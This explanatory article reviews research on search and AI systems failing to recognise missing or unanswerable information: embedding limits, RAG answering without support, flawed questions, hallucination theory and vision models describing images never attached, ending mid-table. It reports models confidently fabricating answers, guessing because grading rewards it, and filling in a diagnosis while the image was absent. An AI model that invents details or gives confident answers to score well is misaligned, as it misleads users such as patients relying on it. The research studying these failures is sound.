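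The LIMIT collection tests real models on 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes. Its 1,000 queries all have the form "who likes X?", and each has exactly two right answers. These answers always come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 possible pairs, so the queries cover nearly every pair. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

| System | Right profiles found in the top 100 of 50,000 | Right profiles found in the top 2 of 46 |
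|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT, which stores several vectors per text | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GritLM | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8% | 19.0% |

The last four rows show ordinary embedding models, which represent each text as a single vector. Promptriever's 18.9 per cent was the best result of any such model. Training one model on similar questions hardly helped, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter was not the main cause of the low scores.

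The theorem alone does not explain these scores. The formula requires only 3 dimensions for pairs from 46 documents. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, without any text, 12 dimensions were enough to return every pair. The models that failed had between 1,024 and 4,096 dimensions. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that other weaknesses must contribute. Training on ordinary language apparently leaves the models unable to use most of the combinations that their size would allow.

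BM25 does well on LIMIT because it effectively has one dimension for every word and the queries repeat the exact words of the profiles. When the researchers replaced the liked items in the small version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score dropped by more than 89 per cent, to below those of most embedding models, while Qwen3's dropped by 39 per cent. Many engines combine keyword and embedding search, but both may well make the same mistake on "hotels without parking".

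### Why one cut-off is not enough

An obvious remedy is to discard every result below a certain similarity and report that nothing was found if none remain. But the same score can mean different things for different queries, as in this invented example:

| Query | Similarity of the relevant document | Similarity of the closest irrelevant document |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
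| C | None exists | 0.75 |

The engine ranks A and B correctly, but no single cut-off works for A, B and C. A cut-off of 0.80 gives the right result for A and C but returns nothing for B. Lowering it to 0.65 fixes the result for B, but it also returns an irrelevant document for A and makes C appear to have an answer.

The cause lies in how researchers train embedding models. For each query, a common training loss compares the relevant document $p$ with a set of other documents:

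$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(q,p_j)/\tau}},$$

where the sum includes $p$ and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the softmax function again, so adding 0.1 to every similarity for one query would not change the loss. Training therefore rewards the right order within a query and does not fix the level of the scores across queries.

In principle, a single cut-off could separate relevant from irrelevant documents for every query, but the usual training doesn't aim for this. In an appendix, Weller and colleagues show that a single cut-off needs at most one more dimension than a different cut-off for each query, if no margin is required.

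Rossi and colleagues at Walmart measured the effect on web questions from Bing. For each of 6,980 questions, the engine retrieved 1,000 passages. The researchers set one similarity cut-off for all questions, which kept 95 per cent of the relevant passages retrieved. For many questions, this cut-off removed either all 1,000 passages or none. They then trained a small network that uses each question's embedding to convert its similarity scores into estimated probabilities of relevance. A single cut-off on these probabilities kept the same share of relevant passages but removed 85 per cent of all passages, compared with 65 per cent for the similarity cut-off. For the question "how much does right at home pay", which had one relevant passage, the similarity cut-off kept 366 passages and the probability cut-off kept 8.

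The improved filter lost relevant passages mostly when queries contained rare words or misspellings, such as "sydeny climate". The experiment also provides little evidence about queries like C. Nearly 99 per cent of the relevant passages were among the 1,000 retrieved, so there were very few questions for which the filter had no relevant passage to find.

Other attempts to choose a cut-off have been simpler. *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (2026) calculated the distances between all the items in a food database, then tried the average distance and the values one standard deviation above and below it as cut-offs. Even the best of these applies the same cut-off to every query. Distance scores that detect inputs unlike a model's training data have a related problem, since they also need a cut-off that works for new cases.

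### What reranking adds

*Reranking* is a second, slower comparison of the query with the best results from the first search. A typical reranker is a *cross-encoder*, a model that reads the query and a document together. It can compare "without parking" directly with the page's text about parking. A model that encodes the page before receiving the query cannot do this.

Rerankers do much better on negation. In tests by van den Elsen and colleagues, the best cross-encoder passed 65.2 per cent of the *NevIR* cases, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model asked to rank the documents, passed 77.3 per cent. Some of the cases o3-mini got wrong required knowledge of the world, such as whether an invitation to an "informal exhibition" counts as an officially organised event. On the small version of LIMIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries at once and found both correct people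 for every query.

A reranker cannot restore a document that the search left out. On the full LIMIT collection, Promptriever's top 100 contained only 18.9 per cent of the right profiles, so even a perfect reranker would miss the other 81 per cent. Reranking also only orders the candidates, so if all of them are irrelevant, one still comes first unless the developer adds a test that can reject them all.

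### Answers written from passages that lack the answer

Many assistants pass search results to a language model, which writes an answer from them. This is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. If the search for hotels without parking returns pages about hotels with parking, the model might recommend one of those hotels. The user sees only a fluent answer, not the ranked list or the scores. But the model has both the question and the passages, so it could point out that they do not match. A model answering without documents has no passages to compare with the question.

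*Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google, labels each question by whether the supplied text contains enough to answer it. Models often answered when the text was insufficient, according to the summary of this work in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026). The labels have only two values, so a text that covers part of a question counts as insufficient.

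Mohammadi's own pilot, from November 2026, used five questions that he wrote with three parts each, and scored each part separately. One question asked whether a visa applicant must pay the UK health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether family members are covered. Each question came with six versions of the reference material, which covered one, two or all three parts. Some versions could easily lead a model to a wrong inference. One stated that applicants pay the surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys, so a model might conclude that healthcare is free for everyone.

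The test used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, with five responses per case. The initial prompt contained only the material and a statement that the model was an advisory assistant. A language model judged the answers.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims on uncovered parts, initial prompt | 71% | 90% |
| The same, with an added instruction | 0% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered, with the instruction | 0% | 7% |

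The instruction was to answer only from the material and to say when it did not cover part of the question. The models could therefore leave part of a question unanswered, but mostly didn't without being asked. Llama also withheld some answers it could have given, which is called false abstention.

Claude Haiku 4.5 itself was the judge for these figures. When Mohammadi replaced it with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rates were 85 and 93 per cent before the instruction, and 2 and 9 per cent after. The size of the drop was similar with both judges, but the comparison between the models changed. Under the initial prompt, Haiku rated its own overall performance higher than Llama's, while Sonnet's ratings showed no clear difference.

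With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors were in the parts that the material did cover, where the models overstated what it said. "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a plain "No", and a test score that most programmes require became the score that the applicant needs. Haiku as judge found added claims of this kind in 2 per cent of its own covered answers and 8 per cent of Llama's, while Sonnet found them in 17 and 19 per cent. Mohammadi's hand labels also agreed with the judges less often on these cases. Readers can easily miss these errors, because the answer comes from the source and only a qualification is missing.

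The pilot is small, with 30 cases by a single author, and it did not test either model with a real search engine. Its missing evidence also left fairly clear gaps, whereas a search engine tends to return something similar instead. Mohammadi cites a 2026 study by Setiawan in which telling models to abstain helped when the passages lacked the evidence but failed when they were misleading. Pages about hotels with parking may be closer to misleading passages.

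A larger competition mostly avoided this difficulty by accident. In one part of SemEval-2026 Task 8, systems had to answer the last question in a conversation from supplied passages, and 97 of the 507 questions were unanswerable. Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues (2026), in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, came first of 26 teams with a score of 0.783, against 0.639 for the best baseline. Their system collected answers from seven language models and had another model choose the best supported one. They also reported, as a flaw in the test, that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their program returned "I don't have an answer" whenever the passages were missing, which earned full marks on those questions.

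The team argues that its result does not depend on this shortcut, because the combined system also beat the best single model on answerable questions, but the margin was only 0.785 to 0.782. The 97 questions also did not test whether a system can recognise that a passage on the right subject lacks the answer, a situation that top-$k$ search creates. Bondarenko and colleagues recommend adding irrelevant passages to future versions.

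Empty examples are also worse for training a separate check. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict, from a language model's internal activity, whether a passage answers a question. For unanswerable questions, one version was trained with the original passage, such as a text about the Eastern Bloc paired with a question about the Western Bloc, and another was trained with no passage. The researchers then tested both versions on questions that always came with a passage.

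They measured how often a classifier scored a randomly chosen answerable case higher than an unanswerable one. Training with real passages gave 95 per cent for one language model and 93 per cent for another, compared with 92 and 90 per cent when the passages were empty. Both versions were then calibrated the same way, so moving the threshold could not have closed the gap.

When the better classifier was used to block doubtful answers, it let through more correct answers, but also more answers to unanswerable questions. For one of the two language models, the researchers could not show that using it was better than leaving the answers unfiltered. They had chosen the threshold that gave the best average score. Earlier, they had tried to limit the number of answers to unanswerable questions, but that also blocked many correct answers.

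## Language models and questions that have no answer

Sometimes a retrieved passage lacks an answer that exists elsewhere. In other cases the question itself is flawed, and no search would find an answer. Language models often answer such questions anyway.

### Four kinds of unanswerable question

Some questions are *formally impossible*, such as one that asks for the cotangent of −540°. The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine, and the sine of −540° is zero, so the cotangent is undefined. *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports that models sometimes answer 0.

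Other questions are *not settled by the evidence*. For example, no document can establish today whether Bitcoin will cost more in 30 days, which is one of the questions in Aggarwal (2026), *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*. This differs from a passage that leaves out a fact, since a better passage may supply it.

A question can also rest on a *false premise*. One example collected in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) states that quenching is the same as tempering, then asks how enthalpy matters in metallurgy. Quenching and tempering are different treatments of metal, but GPT-4 explained enthalpy without correcting the mistake.

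Finally, a question can be *underspecified*. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who was the president?", whose answer depends on the year. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with more at stake, in which a dog's owner has a prescription for 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but does not mention the dog's weight. The dose would be 50 milligrams for a 10-kilogram dog and 150 for a 30-kilogram one. A model that assumes 20 kilograms and replies "100 milligrams" has silently replaced the owner's question with one about a 20-kilogram dog.

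Depending on the question, the model should say that the cotangent is undefined, that nobody can predict Bitcoin's price, that quenching is not tempering, or that it needs the dog's weight. "I don't know" would be better than a made-up answer in all four cases, but it fully answers only the Bitcoin question.

### Why imitation produces errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain why models guess even when they could answer "I don't know". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

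The first part of their explanation concerns *pretraining*, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that imitation can produce errors even if every statement in the text is true. A model that writes only true statements could also be used to tell true statements from false ones, so writing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a statement is true.

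Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of plausible errors, and $\hat{p}(x)$ the probability that the model writes statement $x$. To use the model as a judge, accept $x$ as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$. Then test the judge on a mixture of half training text and half errors picked at random. If $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model writes an error and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of the mixture that it misjudges,

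$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The two halves of the mixture have equal weight, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of random errors that the judge accepts plus the share of training text that it rejects. Every accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model writes accepted errors at least as often as the judge accepts random ones. The share of training text that the judge rejects differs by at most $\delta$ from the probability that the model writes something the judge would reject. Anything it would reject is either an error or one of at most $|V|$ valid statements, each with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. Adding these amounts gives the bound.

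$\delta$ is a basic measure of miscalibration that compares how much of the training text and of the model's output lies above the cut-off. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could reduce its loss just by scaling the probabilities above the cut-off up or down.

A good model can accurately classify spellings as right or wrong because spelling follows patterns, so the bound barely limits how few spelling errors it can make. Birthdays have no such pattern, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If someone's birthday was not in the training text, the model can classify dates little better than chance, and it will usually write a wrong one.

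The number of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many are missing from it. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The guaranteed minimum is lower because their theorem subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows. With $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for a hundred million.

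This does not make errors inevitable in every system. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could avoid them by answering what it covers and replying "I don't know" to everything else, but its output would be a poor imitation of ordinary text. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, so we need another explanation for why they still guess.

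### Why grading rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute that persistence mainly to grading. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed work this way, and the tenth may score "I don't know" below an answer that contains false statements.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions with four options each. Both can answer 60 correctly and can do no better than chance on the other 40. One leaves those 40 blank and scores 60. The other guesses, gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. A developer who chooses by score will pick the second model, even though it gave about 30 wrong answers and the first gave none.

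The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) A guess with a 50 per cent chance of being right now scores $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ on average, so the model does better to abstain. In the 100-question test, the guessing model's score falls to $60 + 10 - 90 = -20$, and the cautious model still scores 60.

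| Chance of being right | Plain grading | $t = 0.5$, penalty 1 | $t = 0.75$, penalty 3 | $t = 0.9$, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Several Indian entrance exams have penalized wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. The same model can then do best at every level of caution by answering only when its confidence is high enough. They want established tests to adopt this rule, because a few separate tests for false statements cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

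The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. If a model is 95 per cent confident in a false answer, the rule still favours giving it. The theory also assumes that whether an answer is correct depends only on the question and the response, so it does not cover a user who asks about "phones" and means landlines. Many underspecified questions are like this. The paper puts most of the blame on public tests, but developers, including OpenAI, where three of the four authors work, choose what their own training rewards.

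One result from Kirichenko and colleagues fits the account. They tested versions of Tülu 3 that its developers had released from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved while the model learned from sample answers and human preferences, then worsened after a stage that rewarded answers a program could check, many of them in mathematics. But this last stage differed from the earlier ones in more than its grading. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same questions, once with a penalty for wrong answers and once without.

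### What models notice when asked

A model might answer a faulty question because it misses the fault, or because the request doesn't prompt it to check. Ahn and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. About 100 students supplied science questions containing mistakes, and the test used 1,000 that two annotators both judged unsolvable. The researchers asked the model each question without a hint, then with a hint to point out any problem, and finally asked whether the question had a fault.

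| Model | Plain request | With a hint | Asked about faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The percentages show how often the models identified a fault. The last column probably overstates their ability, because every question in the test was faulty, and a model that always replied "yes, there is a fault" would score 100 per cent. Still, the models gave reasons as well as a verdict, and GPT-4's reasons were often specific.

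The researchers compared 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses. In each pair, GPT-4 found the fault in a question when asked for it, but answered the same question when it was posed plainly. In about 35 per cent of the pairs, it did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, a deck has 543 clubs, and Jake holds 561 and returns 111. GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 = 93, although Jake could not have taken 18 more clubs than the deck contained. In about 25 per cent, as with quenching and tempering, GPT-4 answered only the part of the question that made sense.

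An answer to a faulty question can still be useful. Another example asks for a classifier's F1 score, given 95 per cent accuracy, 90 per cent precision and 85 per cent recall on balanced data. These figures are inconsistent, because that precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88 per cent. But the F1 score depends only on precision and recall, and GPT-4 correctly calculated it from them as 0.874, though it should have mentioned the inconsistency.

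Su and Cardie avoided the problem of having only faulty questions by giving ten models 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. They did noticeably worse on the clear ones, which they often called ambiguous too, so part of their apparent ability to detect ambiguity was a tendency to call questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, judging 90 per cent of the clear questions correctly but at most 27 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

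When the models were asked to answer the same questions, they almost always did so directly. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions. These questions averaged about four possible readings each, so a direct answer usually meant choosing one without telling the user. Retrieved passages made the answers more accurate but made requests for clarification even rarer. The prompt asked for an answer, which may have discouraged the models from asking for clarification. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

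### A signal inside the model

Du and Hu looked for signs that a model recognizes an impossible question before it writes anything. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*. They recorded these states in 11 open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, for mathematics and programming questions that were either answerable or formally impossible.

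They first removed from the hidden states the main patterns that answerable questions share, such as topic and format. They then averaged what was left for the impossible questions and for the answerable ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, and a new question scores higher the more closely its hidden state points that way. A randomly chosen impossible question outscored a randomly chosen answerable one about 94 per cent of the time (an average AUC of 0.939, where guessing gives 0.5).

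Models also have a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which earlier research found by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. The average cosine similarity between this direction and the one for impossible questions was 0.087, an angle of about 85 degrees. It would be close to 1 if models handled both kinds of request through the same mechanism. Du and Hu conclude that the models register the impossibility but do not connect it to the mechanism that produces refusals.

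That conclusion depends partly on how the researchers measured the angle. When they left in the shared patterns of topic and format, the average similarity was 0.240 and the highest was 0.781. They show that these patterns account for most of the overlap. They acknowledge that models may decline in other ways that their comparison would miss.

A model may not use a signal that can be read from it, so they also changed the hidden states of four models while the models were writing. Adding the direction made Mistral-7B treat more answerable questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer more impossible ones. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. The other three models responded less consistently, and one of them did not respond reliably to either change on mathematics. Language models helped label the responses, and the first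 author checked only the uncertain cases.

Du and Hu use "the model knows" to mean only that the hidden state contains a signal that a simple calculation can read. This is less than knowledge in the ordinary sense, because the researchers supplied the labels that define the direction, and a hidden state can contain information that never affects the output. The steering results are stronger evidence because they show that the signal can change what a model writes. A model's correct judgment of a question when asked is also stronger evidence, since no outside observer has to read the signal, but the request prompts the check. These results do not show that a model noticed the fault while answering and ignored it. They suggest that the models could have recognised the fault in many of these questions if something had made them check.

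It is also strongest for mathematics and programming, where a formal rule determines whether an answer exists. For questions about a passage, adding the direction changed the responses by only 4 to 24 percentage points.

### Invented evidence

An assistant that gives advice usually receives data along with the question. Aggarwal tested whether such data would lead models to answer questions whose answers nobody can know. Aggarwal asked twelve models whether a share price would be higher after ten trading days. They could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models answered 6.5 per cent of the questions without data, but 54.0 per cent when the prompt included a full panel of market indicators. When the panel belonged to a different company, they answered 3.5 per cent.

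A further experiment tested whether the panel's information mattered or only its appearance. Some prompts showed a real panel, and others a false one in which every figure came from a different date. The models answered 37.6 per cent of the time with the real panel and 36.8 per cent with the false one, compared with 24.5 per cent when they saw only a few indicators. The false figures were consistent with one another, so the models could not have detected them from the panel alone.

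These averages conceal large differences between models. Three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, with their answer rate rising from 1.4 per cent with a few indicators to 40.3 per cent with either full panel. Three other models answered nearly every time regardless of the panel, and two showed a weak effect. Four never answered, although one mostly produced output that the test could not parse.

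Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even one with a probability close to 50 per cent. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 reduces the commitment rate from 54.0 per cent to 7.5 per cent. Telling a client that the chance of a rise is 53 per cent conveys the uncertainty fairly honestly, so most of these answers were less misleading than the headline figure suggests. The stated probabilities were still slightly less accurate than always saying 50 per cent, with an average squared error of 0.281 compared with 0.250.

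As with faulty science questions, prompting the models to check made a large difference. Telling them to decide first whether the outcome was knowable cut the share of answers from 54.0 to 10.2 per cent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6 per cent. The models answered a question they had already judged unpredictable in only 4 of 910 cases.

### Training models to check first

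Ahn and colleagues tried to make the check part of ordinary answering. For each faulty training question, they collected two responses from Qwen2.5-72B, one when it was simply asked to answer and one when it was asked about faults. They then trained the model on both, marking the start of each response as an answer or a diagnosis. The trained model begins every response with one of the two markers, so it has to choose between answering and diagnosing before it writes anything else.

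A response contains one marker and perhaps hundreds of other words, so an ordinary training loss would give the choice of marker very little weight. The researchers calculated the loss on the marker separately and added the average loss on the rest. They also gave diagnoses more weight than answers. Without any hint, the model identified 67.8 per cent of the faulty questions, up from 10.8. Its score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, fell only slightly, from 34.15 to 33.93 per cent.

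The training's effect on valid questions is less clear than that comparison suggests, because each training question had been judged faulty by at least one annotator. A version of the model trained on a GPT model's responses diagnosed a fault instead of answering in about 13 per cent of the valid questions in a causal reasoning test, but did not do this on GPQA. For the version that reached 67.8 per cent, the paper reports accuracy on these tests but not how often it wrongly abstained.

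Many of the remaining errors are silent substitutions. One question describes a robot arm that lifts gears weighing −2 and −5 kilograms, and the model solved it as though the weights were positive. Another asks how many electrons an atom has when its first two levels are full, and offers 2, 4 or 6. The model chose 6, but the correct number is 10, which is not among the options. The researchers give the answer as 8, so the labels in this collection also contain mistakes.

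The researchers also count as an error a model's reply about how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill in ten years. The question gives no pool size, so the model stated that it was assuming 200,000 litres and calculated about 0.91 pools. Because this substitution is visible, the user can replace the assumed size with another, and many users would prefer this answer to a refusal.

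Aggarwal trained a much smaller, 3-billion-parameter model on 540 artificial examples, mostly involving dice, coins, jars and timers. The trained model then declined all 40 of the original questions about share prices. But the effect depended on the model being able to reason before it answered. When the required format prevented this, one run of a variant answered all 48 of its unpredictable questions.

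### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many recent models write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. More reasoning might give a model more chances to notice a fault, but it might also help the model construct a convincing answer. The two largest tests of this appear to have conflicting results.

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. They included most of the kinds described above, as well as questions whose answers may have changed since training and questions of personal opinion. The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24 per cent less on average. Reasoning for longer made s1.1's answers to valid questions more accurate, but its abstention on unanswerable mathematics and science questions stayed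 about the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The reasoning models expressed uncertainty more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. They also invented missing details and then answered as if the user had supplied them. A language model judged whether each response was an abstention and agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. An instruction listing situations where a model should not answer helped both types of model.

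Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, used some of the same questions for a different task. A model receives up to 30 problems and a limited number of tokens, the units of text it generates. Before solving any problems, it must submit a plan that lists which ones it will attempt, in what order, and how many tokens each will get. The researchers replaced some problems with unanswerable ones from GPQA-Abstain, which Kirichenko's group made by deleting the background from science questions. Leaving an unanswerable problem out of the plan counts as detecting it.

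Ten models took the test both with and without extended reasoning. Average detection rose from 0.26 to 0.47, and eight of the ten models improved. A model could also raise its detection by leaving out everything, so the researchers combined detection with the share of answerable problems in the plan:

$$J = \text{detection} + \text{coverage} - 1.$$

Suppose 15 of 30 problems are unanswerable. A plan that omits 7 of those and 3 of the answerable ones has detection 7/15 and coverage 12/15, so $J = 7/15 + 12/15 - 1 \approx 0.27$. An empty plan has detection 1 and coverage 0, so $J = 0$. Extended reasoning raised $J$ in all ten models, so the improvement did not come only from omitting more problems.

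| | AbstentionBench | TRIAGE |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers compared | Two reasoning models and the ordinary models they came from | Ten models, each with extended reasoning on and off |
| What the model had to do | Answer one question | Choose which problems to attempt |
| What counted as success | The final answer abstained | The plan left the problem out |
| Average effect of reasoning | Abstention fell by 24 per cent | Detection rose from 0.26 to 0.47 |

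The results are compatible, since AbstentionBench measures what further training did to two models, while TRIAGE measures what happens when the same model reasons for longer. A TRIAGE plan also gives the model a reason to consider whether each problem is worth attempting, much as an explicit question about faults does, while an ordinary request prompts it to answer. Reasoning could therefore improve recognition when a model chooses among problems and still lead to fewer abstentions when it has to answer. Testing this would require giving the same models both tasks.

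Omitting a problem from a plan is also weaker evidence that the model recognized it as unanswerable than explaining why it has no answer. The model may have omitted the problem because it seemed too difficult or likely to use too many resources. Even with extended reasoning, the plans included more than half of the unanswerable problems.

Models can still fail when abstention is a listed choice. Aggarwal also gave twelve models questions about future cryptocurrency prices, sports results and rainfall, again with the option to decline. When the prompts contained the most data, two OpenAI models answered every question. Some of the rainfall answers may have been reasonable, because the data included a forecast, but the prices were close to unpredictable. All twelve models could read the data, since they were almost always right about questions that it settled. The two that never declined may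 not have detected that the other outcomes were unpredictable.

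## Missing images, wrong images and silence

A question can be answerable in itself but reach the model without the picture, video or recording it is about. An upload may fail, a program may pass on the text without the attachment, or someone may attach the wrong patient's scan. Many *vision-language models*, which accept images as well as text, then answer as if they had received the right image.

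### Descriptions of images nobody attached

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds, number plates and circuit diagrams. They sent the questions to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with no image attached and no mention that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described the absent images more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers call such a description a *mirage*.

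The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each citing structures typical of the tissue it named.

Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most of them. The companies' own chat interfaces produced fewer mirages than direct access to the models, but adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" removed most of that advantage.

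To study medical mirages, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses, but diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered it. This result covers only one model. The prompt also falsely stated that it came with an image, though a hospital's software could make the same false statement if it counted an attachment that later got lost.

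### A diagnosis based on the patient's description

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026) used nearly the same prompt with newer models and added a sentence giving the patient's age, race and sex. Claude Opus 4.7 declined all 100 requests to diagnose a "skin mole" when the prompt gave no details about the patient. When the prompt began "I am a 65-year-old white man", it diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 responses. Changing "skin mole" to "skin lesion" made it decline all 100 again.

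GPT-5.4 diagnosed sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in 77 per cent of responses about chest X-rays of 32-year-old Black men, and equally often for Black women of that age. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely gave any diagnosis.

Melanoma is more common in older white men, and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have used real differences in risk. Vohra could not separate the effect of these differences from bias in the training text. Differences in risk might explain which disease a model names, but they don't justify diagnosing melanoma 94 times out of 100, because most moles are harmless even in older men.

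The models had to fill in a form with separate fields for a diagnosis and an explanation, and they could leave the diagnosis empty. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in the explanation that the image was missing but still entered a disease as the diagnosis. A program that copied only the diagnosis would lose this warning. The form also had a field for whether an image was present, and Claude answered yes in all 100 responses, so checking this field would have caught none of the errors.

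### High test scores without the images

A mirage can contain the right answer. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without them.

Luck explains only part of that. On a yes-or-no test, guessing scores 50 per cent, which is 62.5 per cent of a score of 80. But on a medical test with five options per question, where guessing would score 20 per cent, GPT-5.1 scored 44 per cent without images and 65.5 per cent with them.

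The researchers then trained a text-only language model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model had 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. On unseen questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average.

The model had learned patterns in the wording of the test's questions and answer options, and the unseen questions had similar patterns. This does not mean that it could diagnose patients. The radiologists presumably had not studied 100,000 examples of the test, so the comparison mainly reveals a weakness in the test.

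GPT-5.1's scores fell when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On a test covering 30 academic subjects, it did better without this instruction in 23 subjects and worse in 5. They suggest that a model told to guess relies on obvious clues in the question, while one that answers as if it had the image also uses subtler patterns from its training. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores alone. The instruction also asked for a written reason, which may have changed the answers. If they are right, developers who ask models to guess will fail to identify many of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

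Models may also ignore images that they do receive. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in which a model gave almost the same response with and without the image. Simple classifiers using the internal activity of two open models could identify such responses to radiology questions 72 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for a classifier that used only the text. The researchers hypothesise that some mirages come from patterns in the wording and others from a false image that the model builds internally, but their evidence for two separate causes is indirect.

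### Why training does not prevent mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain mirages by what the usual training loss measures. This is the same loss as for the pet classifier. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest average loss for a model that uses the image is the entropy $H(A \mid Q,V)$, the uncertainty that remains about the answer once both question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, it is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

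$$H(A \mid Q)-H(A \mid Q,V)=I(A;V \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds to the question. Their first proposition is that ignoring the image costs a model only this much.

Suppose every training question asks whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the X-ray is always enough to answer it. A model that reads X-rays perfectly has a loss of 0. If 90 per cent of the X-rays show no fracture, a model that ignores them and always gives "no fracture" a probability of 0.9 and "fracture" a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$.

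| X-rays without a fracture | Average loss when the model ignores the X-ray |
|---|---|
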